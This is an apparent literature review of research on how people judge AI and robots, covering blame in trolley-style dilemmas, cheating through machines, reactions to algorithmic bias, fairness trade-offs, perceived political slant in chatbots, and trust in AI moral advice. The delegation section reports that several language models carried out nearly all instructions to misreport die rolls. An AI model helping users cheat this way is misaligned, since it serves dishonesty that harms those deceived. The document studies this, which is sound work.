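In a sacrificial dilemma, someone has to choose whether to kill one person to save several others. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared how people judge humans and robots in such a dilemma, in two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice the one person, and blamed the robot more than the human if it didn't. They generally thought it permissible for the human to make the sacrifice, but still blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

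Perhaps people understand why a human can't bring himself to kill, but see no such excuse for a robot. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) later compared Americans and Japanese. Bonnefon and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that people tend to blame a human more for making the sacrifice than for refusing to, but that this tendency disappears or even reverses when a machine makes the decision.

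Experiments in China gave a different result. Hedrih (2023), in *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, describes three studies of undergraduates by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues. In the first, 195 students read about a runaway trolley that would kill five people unless someone diverted it towards one other person. They blamed an AI more than a human, whether or not it diverted the trolley. In the second, the only way to save the five was to push someone off a footbridge. Students condemned pushing more than doing nothing, and they judged the AI and the human similarly.

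These students seem to have objected to the AI making the choice at all, as many of Bigman and Gray's participants did, rather than to the rule it followed. The difference from the earlier results may be cultural, but it could also be because the Chinese participants were students, with an average age of 19 in the first two studies. Even in the United States, the effect doesn't always appear. In Chen and Xie's experiment, described earlier, Americans were as likely to think it permissible for a robot to divert the train as for a human to do so.

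The effect also depends on the scenario. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. People blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed an AI about equally for either choice. This may be because people see a pilot who cancels as letting down his commanders, but don't think of an AI as having that kind of duty.

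People care about whom a robot saves as well as how many. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people, in which a robot or a human had to choose whom to rescue after an accident. Doing nothing wasn't an option. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. Malle and colleagues' participants may therefore have been objecting mainly to a robot that does nothing. Whom a self-driving car should save is a separate question, because it is about the rule the car should follow rather than blame afterwards.

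### Acting through a machine

People can also use an AI to do something dishonest for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a die-rolling task. Participants saw the results of ten rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person would earn about 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

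The first experiment randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

| Method | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
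| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let those in the machine groups choose whether to delegate. Among those who did, honesty was about the same as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the method made it easier to cheat discreetly, but about half delegated whichever method they had. People therefore don't seem to have delegated in order to cheat, although many cheated once they were using the machine.

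The researchers think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say "report a six when I roll a two", and can tell herself that the machine decided how to pursue it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development describes this as "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions" in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

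This can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by 20 points among people who wrote rules, and they had to spell out the lie if they wanted to cheat. Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected that drop. People may find it easier to approve a policy of lying in advance than to lie about a roll they have just seen. The dial may also have made cheating look more common, because its five intermediate settings gave people a way to compromise. The main results held, however, when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories.

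In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine in ordinary language, which is how people now usually instruct AI. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the rate for written rules. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

The main difference was in how often people and AI models complied. The researchers recruited another 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them to comply. When told to cheat fully, many refused and reported honestly instead. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's instructions, but a ban that specific has to be rewritten for every task.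 These models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. Köbis and colleagues ran a similar study about tax evasion to check whether the findings held for a more familiar kind of dishonesty.

These experiments measure how people behave when they act through a machine, not how much others blame them for it. The third study comes closest to measuring blame. Outsiders who read the instructions saw no more dishonesty in those meant for machines than in those meant for humans. But they were judging written instructions, which give much more evidence of what a person intended than a dial setting does.

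This matters in business, where instructions often take the form of goals. Köbis and colleagues mention a rent-setting algorithm that its makers advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and that engaged in unlawful price-fixing. A landlord could have used it without ever asking anyone to fix prices. Awad and colleagues worry that people will learn to set things up so that the machine gets blamed. They cite suspicions that some American judges rely on risk scores partly to protect themselves if a prisoner they release commits a crime. In one such case, public attention focused on the algorithm rather than the judge.

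### The company, the manager and the state

It is unclear what people mean when they blame a car. They may mean the company that made it. In Awad and colleagues' experiments, some participants rated the car and others the company, and the ratings were similar. People may also mean only that the car caused the death, as they might blame a forest fire for driving families from their homes without thinking it should be punished. A high blame score therefore doesn't show that people want the machine's maker punished.

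Blaming a machine needn't mean blaming the people behind it less. Dawtry and Callan also asked about the manager responsible for workers' safety. Participants blamed the manager about equally whether the accident involved a "robot" or a "machine", even though they blamed the robot more than the machine. This should somewhat reassure people who fear that companies could escape blame by calling their products autonomous. However, the manager in these stories was explicitly responsible for preventing accidents, and responsibility is seldom so clear in real organisations.

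Some people also blame whoever oversold the technology. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* cites an analysis of social media comments about automated car crashes, in which people blamed the driving system, the human driver and the publicity for the vehicles. A driver who looks away from the road because an advertisement called her car "self-driving" has an excuse that the crash vignettes leave out. If researchers offer only "driver" and "car" as answers, they can't learn how many people would rather blame the marketing department or the regulator that approved the car.

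### From cars to chatbots and agents

Bonnefon and colleagues caution that the findings about crashes may not apply in other fields, and call for more evidence from outside driving. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, provides some. In three studies with 628 people, a human and a machine acted independently in driving, medicine or military operations, and either could break a norm. Participants blamed whichever had broken the norm, and did not generally favour the human or the machine. The more they blamed one, the less they tended to blame the other.

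This matches Awad and colleagues' finding for cases where only one party is at fault, and suggests that it holds outside driving. Their finding that people blame the human more when both fail is harder to generalise, because it may depend on the human's role as a supervisor. In Meier and colleagues' study, humans and machines worked side by side, with neither in charge of the other.

An AI agent's rank may also affect how much people blame it. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* found that people were more lenient towards humanlike agents with a junior position in a team. People may therefore blame an agent less if a company calls it an "assistant" rather than a "manager", even if it does the same work.

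Users of chatbots and AI agents often write the instructions that lead to the harm, whereas the user of a car chooses a destination. This difference should also affect blame. Suppose a small business owner tells an agent to "clear out old customer files", and it deletes records that she is legally required to keep. If the agent asked her to approve each deletion and she clicked yes without reading, she resembles the driver who failed to take over. The crash studies suggest that people would blame her even if nobody could realistically have checked hundreds of requests. If the agent acted overnight without asking, she is closer to a passenger in a car with no steering wheel, but she also chose the vague instruction, and passengers don't usually do anything comparable.

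## How do people judge biased AI?

People tend to be less angry when a machine discriminates than when a person does, which is not the case for car crashes. Many also expect AI to be fairer than people.

In the 2026 round of the Ipsos survey described earlier, an average of 55% of people trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias towards any group, while 47% trusted other people not to. In some countries, including Great Britain, Australia and New Zealand, more people trusted humans than AI. Only 38% of Britons trusted AI on this, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. The averages have hardly changed since 2024, when they were 54% and 45%, but TrendWatching reports that in 2024 Ireland was the only one of 32 countries where people trusted humans more. Doubts about AI's fairness may have spread in English-speaking countries since then, though a shift of a few points could have changed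 the order where the two figures were close.

The survey doesn't compare a human and a machine doing the same job. A respondent may think of a racist neighbour when asked about "people" and a chatbot that suggests recipes when asked about "AI", so her answers don't show whether she would prefer a person or an AI to assess her loan application.

### Less outrage at a program

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, compared reactions to discrimination by algorithms and by people. They took the idea for their stories from a program that Amazon developed to screen job applicants, which marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the program and said it had never used it. In the experiments, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because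 female applicants had received low ratings at the first stage. Half the participants read that an HR specialist had given the ratings, and the other half read that an algorithm had.

The table shows average ratings from three of the experiments, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Algorithm | HR specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced motive | 59.4 | 74.7 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61.1 | 73.4 |
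| Outrage at the company, before learning of the discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| Outrage at the company, after learning of it | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49.1 | 66.6 |

Bigman and colleagues think people are less outraged because they are less likely to believe an algorithm dislikes women. Once they accounted for how prejudiced participants thought the decision-maker was, no clear difference in outrage remained. As with the parole ratings discussed earlier, this kind of analysis can't show causation.

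The researchers therefore varied the motive that people might see in the algorithm. Some participants read that it came from a company known as a hostile place for women to work. Others read that it came from a company that was run by women and paid men and women equally. Outrage at the same discrimination averaged 5.83 out of 7 in the first case and 4.96 in the second. The algorithm from the sexist company caused about as much outrage as a human did (5.85). But participants may simply have disliked that company and therefore anything it made.

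Another test gave the theory less support. Describing the algorithm as humanlike, with its own tastes and opinions, made it seem more prejudiced (59.8 versus 46.4), but outrage stayed at about 52. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people are also more forgiving of humanlike machines, and that this offset the outrage caused by the apparent prejudice.

The difference between outrage at humans and outrage at algorithms also appeared for race and age discrimination. In five further studies, its size ranged from a Cohen's *d* of 0.26 to 0.80, and it was smallest in the largest study, which used a roughly representative British sample. In two of the main experiments, the difference was unclear at first, so the researchers recruited more people. Extending a study after seeing the results makes a false positive more likely, but they registered the extensions in advance and the results held up under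 a stricter test.

Ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain the leniency. Among 155 people working in Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI had a larger gap between their outrage at the human and their outrage at the algorithm.

However, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports the opposite. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, and it isn't clear why the results differ. Whether people see less prejudice in machines may therefore depend on details of the scenario.

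### What it means for the company

A company can't rely on an algorithm to protect its reputation. As the table shows, before participants learned of any discrimination, they were angrier at the company that used an algorithm than at the one that used an HR specialist. Their anger at the algorithm company then rose less, so the two ended up roughly level. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024), a philosophical paper, offers a reason for the initial anger. It argues that people find it dehumanising when an organisation hands a serious decision to something without a conscience, and that the humans in charge can then avoid feeling guilty about the result.

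An algorithm may protect a company more in court. In the experiment on liability, 225 men read that the rejected women were suing under an American law that bans discrimination at work. The men were less willing to hold the company liable if an algorithm had rated the applicants. But they had also read that this kind of lawsuit required proof of intentional prejudice. It's reasonable to see less proof of intent when a program may have picked up a pattern from old data without anyone at the company wanting it to. The result doesn't show that people would excuse the company if intent didn't matter, or that women would judge it the same way.

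People may also blame the humans behind the system. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), discrimination increased blame for an AI system's developer and user, as it normally would for a human wrongdoer, but not for the system itself. The paper warns that a muted reaction to the machine could help make harmful stereotypes seem normal.

Bigman and colleagues also found that people praised a company less for its high share of women if an algorithm was responsible (41.9 against 50.8 out of 100). This fits their theory, because someone who doubts that a machine can be sexist will probably also doubt that it cares about equality.

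Even if one biased program causes little outrage, it may damage trust in others. Bonnefon and colleagues cite research by Longoni and colleagues suggesting that people see machines as more alike than humans are, and so take one machine's bias as a sign that the rest are biased too. If an HR specialist at one bank marks down women, applicants to another bank will probably think no worse of its HR staff. But if the first bank had used a biased program, they might well distrust the second bank's program, even if another company had built it from different data.

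This needn't conflict with the findings on outrage. A person can be less angry at a program than at a sexist manager and still infer more from its failure about what to expect elsewhere. Sometimes she would be right, because many employers may buy the same program. But she may overestimate how long the problem will last. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that people know how hard it is to change a prejudiced human, and so underestimate how easily engineers can correct a program.

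### People who expect unfair treatment

Several studies have found that people who feel at risk of discrimination by humans are among the least averse to decisions by algorithms. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that these people worry enough about human decisions to take a chance on a machine. For example, a woman who expects male managers to reject her may prefer a program she considers far from perfect if she thinks it will treat her better than they would.

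Her expectations of human employers may be accurate. Bigman and colleagues cite an experiment in which American employers responded 50% more often to CVs with a white-sounding name than to equivalent CVs with a Black-sounding one.

But she may know much less about the program. If its developers trained it on the same managers' past decisions, it may have learned to reject women too. When Bigman and colleagues asked 183 people about an algorithm that discriminated, they agreed about equally with three explanations: that it had learned to copy earlier decisions, to follow its programmers' views, or to decide independently. On average, they had no clear idea where the bias came from.

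Bonnefon and colleagues think developers should consider what people at risk want and trust their experience of discrimination, but should also ask whether those people know enough about the algorithm to judge it. They recommend interactive simulations that show people how a system would treat them. This seems better than discounting their preferences, because people who reject algorithms are often no better informed.

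People who are willing to try an algorithm may still not forgive it when it discriminates. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a human did. Among women, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Bigman and colleagues didn't set out to compare the sexes, and most of their participants were judging discrimination against somebody else, so we know little about how victims react.

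### Which kind of fairness?

Most people want algorithms to be fair, but fairness has several definitions, and an algorithm often can't satisfy all of them. Suppose a court uses a program to predict who will commit another crime in two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 50 will, and in group B, 20 will.

A perfect program would flag exactly those people, which means 50% of group A and 20% of group B. This violates *demographic parity*, which requires the same rate of flags in each group. If the court insisted on 35 flags per group, even a perfect program would have to leave unflagged 15 people in group A who will reoffend and wrongly flag 15 people in group B who won't.

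Real programs make mistakes, which creates a further conflict. Suppose a program correctly flags 80% of the people who will reoffend and wrongly flags 20% of those who won't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend and get a flag | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| People who won't reoffend but get a flag | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Share of flagged people who will reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

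The program correctly classifies 80 people in each group, so it is equally accurate for both. It also has the same *false positive rate*, the share of people who won't reoffend that it flags. But a flagged person in group A has an 80% chance of reoffending, compared with 50% in group B. A judge who treats all flags alike will be too harsh on flagged people in group B.

The developers could make the program flag fewer people in group B, so that it flags 12 who will reoffend and three who won't. A flag would then mean an 80% chance of reoffending in both groups. But the false positive rate would be 20% in group A and under 4% in group B, and the program would miss a larger share of the people in group B who will reoffend. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can equalise the rates of both kinds of mistake and make a flag mean the same chance of reoffending in each group.

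This conflict arose over COMPAS, the program for predicting reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program made about as many mistakes for Black defendants as for white ones, but that its mistakes more often harmed Black defendants and more often favoured white ones.

Since programs can't be fair in every sense, researchers have asked the public which sense matters most. Bonnefon and colleagues report that the answer depends on the decision. For university admissions, people seem to prefer demographic parity, which means similar admission rates for every group. For bail, they would rather equalise false positive rates across groups than overall accuracy. For loans, they prefer a rule that prioritises the applicants most likely to repay. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and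 colleagues (2025) mention a study in which people wanted a program that predicts child maltreatment to have equal rates of correct alarms across groups, and equal rates of false alarms.

These preferences make some sense, because a false positive in a bail decision can keep someone in jail who would have done nothing wrong, while many people see a university place as an opportunity that every group should share. But the studies used different methods, so some of the variation may come from how researchers asked the question. Bonnefon and colleagues call for experiments that use the same method to compare several decisions.

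### Equal treatment or making up for the past?

Even treating everyone equally is controversial once people consider past discrimination. Lima and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,193 people in total, one about a program that recommends applicants for job interviews and one about a program that recommends defendants for bail. Some participants read that the program treated people equally regardless of group. Others read that when candidates were similar, it favoured either groups that had suffered past discrimination or groups that had benefited from it.

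People across the political spectrum liked the program that treated everyone equally and condemned the one that favoured privileged groups. Opinions differed on the one that favoured disadvantaged groups. For hiring, liberals rated it as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives thought it as unfair as favouring the privileged. For bail, members of racial minorities rated it as highly as equal treatment, while members of the racial majority rated it as badly as favouring the privileged.

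The stories didn't specify which groups were disadvantaged, and participants differed on which ones were, if any. Lima and colleagues see this as one source of the disagreement about the program. Some participants read a passage explaining that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust, but it didn't change their views of the program. A short account of past injustice may therefore not persuade people who oppose such programs.

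### Does the chatbot take sides?

People also worry about political bias in chatbots. In a June 2026 poll reported in Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026), 57% of American voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events.

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied which AI answers people see as biased. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 language models and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that participants made 180,126 evaluations, comparing answers head to head.

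*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which people rated answers to 30 political questions from eight companies' AI models. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw this slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder slant in models from seven. People saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, which they rated closest to neutral. In one answer that people rated as left-leaning, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba said the death penalty should be abolished because human life is always valuable. The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime.

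In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall writes that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers that seemed unslanted higher in quality than answers slanted in either direction. This is somewhat surprising, since one might expect people to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and better, and said they would be more likely to use the model.

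But an answer can seem neutral and be wrong. In 2024, Google's Gemini did not answer when asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had harmed society more. Hall accepts that a chatbot should sometimes state a fact even if many people see it as partisan. He and his colleagues mostly avoided the problem by choosing topics on which people disagree about values.

A test's instructions can also affect how slanted a model's answers are. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a rerun of a Washington Post test that limited answers to 30 words. Without that limit, the share of ChatGPT's answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and without any of the test's special instructions it fell to 34%. A model has little room to present both sides in one sentence, so people who rate such short answers may be judging the word limit as much as the model.

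Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested newer models with 7,434 Americans and used a different definition of neutrality. They count an answer as neutral if people on opposite sides of an issue approve of it equally, and as strongly as possible. Suppose one answer gets an average approval of 75 out of 100 from supporters of gun control and 45 from opponents, while another gets 65 and 63. The second is more neutral. A refusal to answer might get 20 from both sides, but it wouldn't count as neutral because another answer could get higher approval from both.

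Each participant read one answer on each of four issues, such as abortion or immigration. The most successful format was a short paragraph for each side, followed by an acknowledgement that reasonable people disagree. Approval of these answers differed between the two sides by less than 5% on average. Approval was also less than 10% lower than for answers that presented only the participant's own side.

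Without special instructions, GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama received more approval from liberals than from conservatives on average, but Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI, did not. In Hall and his colleagues' rerun with models from late summer 2025, Grok had seemed the most left-wing and Gemini roughly neutral. The models may have changed, but the studies also used different questions and measured different things. A ranking of companies by political slant therefore goes out of date quickly. Both teams found, using different methods, that people on both sides like balanced answers, so that finding is more reliable.

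Warning people about a chatbot's political bias made it less persuasive in an experiment run in December 2025 and January 2026 (*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2026).

### When an AI accuses someone of prejudice

People's politics can also affect how they judge an AI that detects bias in others. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three experiments with 804 people. Participants read that an AI had found an unusual pattern in someone's decisions. In one story, a loan manager rejected an unusual number of mortgage requests from same-sex couples. In another, a judge ruled against corporations unusually often in pollution cases. Liberals are more likely to see a problem in the first pattern and conservatives in the second.

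In the first experiment, participants were more willing to have the person investigated when the accusation suited their politics, but this had no clear effect on their trust in the AI. In the second, whether the accusation suited their politics also affected trust and perceived fairness. The third measured participants' views on LGBTQ+ rights and the environment directly. People who cared more about these causes were less willing to suspend someone accused of favouring them, and thought the AI's recommendation less fair. They also trusted the AI less in the stories about LGBTQ+ rights, but their trust was not clearly lower in the stories about the environment.

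These effects were modest. In the third experiment, people's general opinion of AI mattered at least as much for trust and perceived fairness as whether the accusation suited them. Liu and Moore's statistical method also assumed from the start that a match would probably matter, which pulls uncertain estimates towards that result. This makes the weaker findings in the second experiment less convincing.

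Liu and Moore had expected conservatives to be more influenced by their politics than liberals, but in the first two experiments liberals were more influenced. Only about a fifth of the participants in those experiments were right of centre, so this is weak evidence about conservatives.

People can support an investigation without thinking better of the AI. They may believe that turning away same-sex couples is a serious wrong and want an inquiry no matter who noticed the pattern. The trust ratings are better evidence that people judge the AI itself by whom it accuses, but those results were less consistent. Still, if a bank uses an AI to settle an argument about prejudice among its staff, people may accept the AI's verdict mainly when they already agree with it. They might treat a human auditor the same way, but Liu and Moore's stories didn't include one.

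## Do people trust and follow moral advice from AI?

An AI can also give moral advice and leave the decision to the user. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to tell her sister that the sister's husband is having an affair. She may find the answer well reasoned, say she would never trust a machine with such a question, and then do what it suggested. In studies, people rate an AI's moral reasoning highly when they don't know its source, but say they trust AI advisers less than human ones. Even so, advice from an AI seems to influence their judgement about as much as advice from a human.

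### Rating the advice blind

In a standard Turing test, a computer passes if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. A machine could fail a moral version of this test by reasoning noticeably better than people do. Allen and colleagues therefore proposed a comparative test, in which judges decide whose answers are more moral.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both versions of the Moral Turing Test with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. The acts included robbing a passer-by at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, the researchers paired one of the best student answers with GPT-4's. Then 286 American adults compared the answers in each pair on qualities such as fairness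 and intelligence. Only seven of them guessed that a machine had written any of the answers.

Participants agreed with GPT-4 more often than with the student and rated it as more virtuous, fair, trustworthy, intelligent and rational, though not more compassionate. The preference was consistent across participants but not very strong. The median participant rated GPT-4 as more intelligent than the student in three more pairs than the reverse, and as more trustworthy in only one more.

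The researchers then revealed that a machine had written one answer in each pair and asked people to identify it. About 80% were right more than half the time. Many said they recognised the machine's answers by their word choice and length, and GPT-4's answers were longer, averaging 405 characters compared with 324 for the others. If people could recognise GPT-4's style, it may also have influenced their earlier ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to the study, makes this objection in its title.

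Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, compared ChatGPT with professional columnists, who should be harder to beat than students writing a few sentences. They showed 404 people a columnist's reply and ChatGPT's, and people found ChatGPT's more balanced, complete and empathetic.

Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated both on 50 dilemmas, without being told that some of the advice came from an AI. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about as nuanced. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language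 than Appiah, which may explain part of its advantage. In an earlier study by the same team, 501 Americans slightly preferred GPT-3.5-turbo's moral explanations to those of other people.

In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that people who read quickly for a small fee may not appreciate an answer that the columnist, Kwame Anthony Appiah, thought about for a long time. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, partly addressed this objection by including 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, to reduce the effect of differences in style. The experts found GPT-4's advice more useful than Appiah's in 55.5% of their choices, which is too close to half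 to show a preference. Laypeople chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time.

The experts' choices make it less likely that GPT-4 merely fooled inattentive readers. But the experts were rating usefulness, and a useful answer to a moral question may still be wrong.

Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. Meincke and colleagues' study used GPT-4, although it appeared in March 2026. The results show that even fairly old models could write moral advice that strangers admired, but not whether people would notice if a newer model reasoned better.

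### When people know the source

The Americans who preferred GPT-4's reasoning in Aharoni and colleagues' study were not keen to ask an AI for moral advice. Their willingness averaged 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Meincke and colleagues measured how much of this reluctance remains after people read the advice. They divided 642 people into three groups and gave each person five dilemmas from Appiah's column.

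| What participants saw | Share of choices that favoured the AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 53.7% |

Naming the sources therefore lowered support for the AI by about seven percentage points. Reading the advice seems to have raised support much more, but the question also changed. The first group said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI, while the other two said which answer was more useful. Someone could prefer a human adviser and still find the chatbot's answer more useful, so some of the 19-point rise may come from the wording.

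In four of the 20 dilemmas, people favoured GPT-4 less after reading its advice. These were less emotional cases, such as whether it was all right to move someone's unattended beach gear. Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), 153 people read justifications for choices in a range of scenarios, some written by humans and some by older GPT-3.5 models. Participants guessed the source of each justification and said whether they agreed with it. In the most distressing dilemmas, such as whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to save five people, they agreed with the AI's justifications more than with the humans'. But they agreed less with justifications they *believed* came from an AI, regardless of the actual source.

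Garcia and colleagues see this as a bias against AI. Readers who find an answer repellent may instead conclude that a machine wrote it. Meincke and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that knowing the source affects people's opinions, because the researchers chose at random who saw the labels.

### Distrust of utilitarian advisers

People also care what kind of moral reasoning an adviser uses. A utilitarian favours whatever does the most good in total, even if it harms someone. In sacrificial dilemmas, people tend to have less trust in someone who would kill one person to save several.

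In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) tested whether this also applies to AI. In their first study, 1,008 people in the UK read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find the people hiding in a cellar. Participants gave their own view and then read advice from a human expert or an AI. The adviser argued either that killing one person would have better consequences overall or that killing is simply wrong.

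People rated the AI as less trustworthy than the human even when both gave the same advice. They were also less willing to trust the AI on other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice.

People also trusted utilitarian advisers less, whether human or AI, when the death was the means of saving the others, as with the baby. They trusted them more when the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room of several people into a room with one. Much of this reflects whether people agreed with the advice. About 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect cases, compared with 42% in the others. But after Myers and Everett accounted for agreement, people trusted utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of case.

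A second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about whom to help. In one, an engineer has planned to spend a week building houses for a charity, but her mother is lonely and housebound after an operation. Only 22% of people favoured the utilitarian choice in such cases, such as building the houses, and they trusted advisers who recommended it less. The difference in trust disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether people agreed with the advice. People seem to have distrusted these advisers because they thought the advice was wrong, whereas disagreement didn't fully explain their distrust of advisers who recommended killing someone.

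Giving utilitarian advice reduced trust in human advisers more than in AI, perhaps because people expected an AI to be utilitarian, as Malle and colleagues' participants expected of a robot. Myers and Everett's participants were more surprised when the AI's advice wasn't utilitarian. The researchers suggest that an AI could therefore help by raising options that human advisers avoid mentioning for fear of seeming callous. But participants still trusted the AI less than human advisers overall.

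The expectation that AI is more utilitarian than humans may not fit real chatbots. The GPT-3.5 models that Garcia and colleagues tested were no more utilitarian than humans, and one was less so in the most distressing dilemmas. But *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. People's expectations should therefore depend on the model and its version.

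Giving good advice may also do little to improve an AI's reputation. Even when Myers and Everett's participants agreed with the AI, they expected to agree with it less in future than with a human who had given the same advice. They seem to have attributed the AI's good advice partly to luck.

### Tone and stakes

A chatbot's manner can also affect whether people trust its advice. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. Each participant discussed stress with a bot for about six minutes. The bot was either warm, with sympathetic phrases and emojis, or formal and efficient. It then gave advice on a moral dilemma involving either a risk of death or some lesser harm.

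Tone alone had little effect on how moral the bot seemed. When the stakes were low, people tended to find the warm bot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotions. When lives were at risk, they saw the formal bot as having more moral agency and emotion, especially if it recommended harming one person to save more people.

People also attributed slightly more moral emotion to the bot when it accepted such a sacrifice than when it refused. This is surprising given Myers and Everett's results, though believing that an adviser cares about saving lives is different from trusting it. The participants were mostly young, urban and well educated. They all judged a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether they would have judged a human adviser differently.

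Giving an AI a humanlike body may not much affect whether people trust its moral advice. Volunteers put moral questions to Delphi, a program trained to answer them, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated both versions highly for moral competence and considered them trustworthy, but were hesitant to rely on such systems in future. They also saw it as a shortcoming that Delphi didn't justify its verdicts.

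### Is a smarter machine a better one?

People may trust an AI's moral advice partly because it is good at other things. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine studies with 3,895 people. In some of them, participants read about either an AI or a man whose intelligence suddenly rose from very low to superhuman. Participants rated both the AI and the man as more moral after the rise, and the change was larger for the AI.

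"Moral" here could mean understanding morality or caring about it. It is reasonable to infer that a more intelligent system might understand moral rules better and predict more accurately which actions will hurt people. It is much less obvious that the system would care more about not hurting anyone, since a person can understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it. Some AI safety researchers defend the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that an agent can combine high intelligence with almost any goal.

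Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were. After the rise in intelligence, ratings of moral competence went up by about 2.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7 for both Tom and OmegaAI. Ratings of moral motivation went up less, but still clearly, and more for OmegaAI (*d* = 1.07) than for Tom (*d* = 0.56).

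Asking people to rate the same character twice may encourage them to change their answers. But the effect on both qualities also appeared in a study where each person read about only one level of intelligence.

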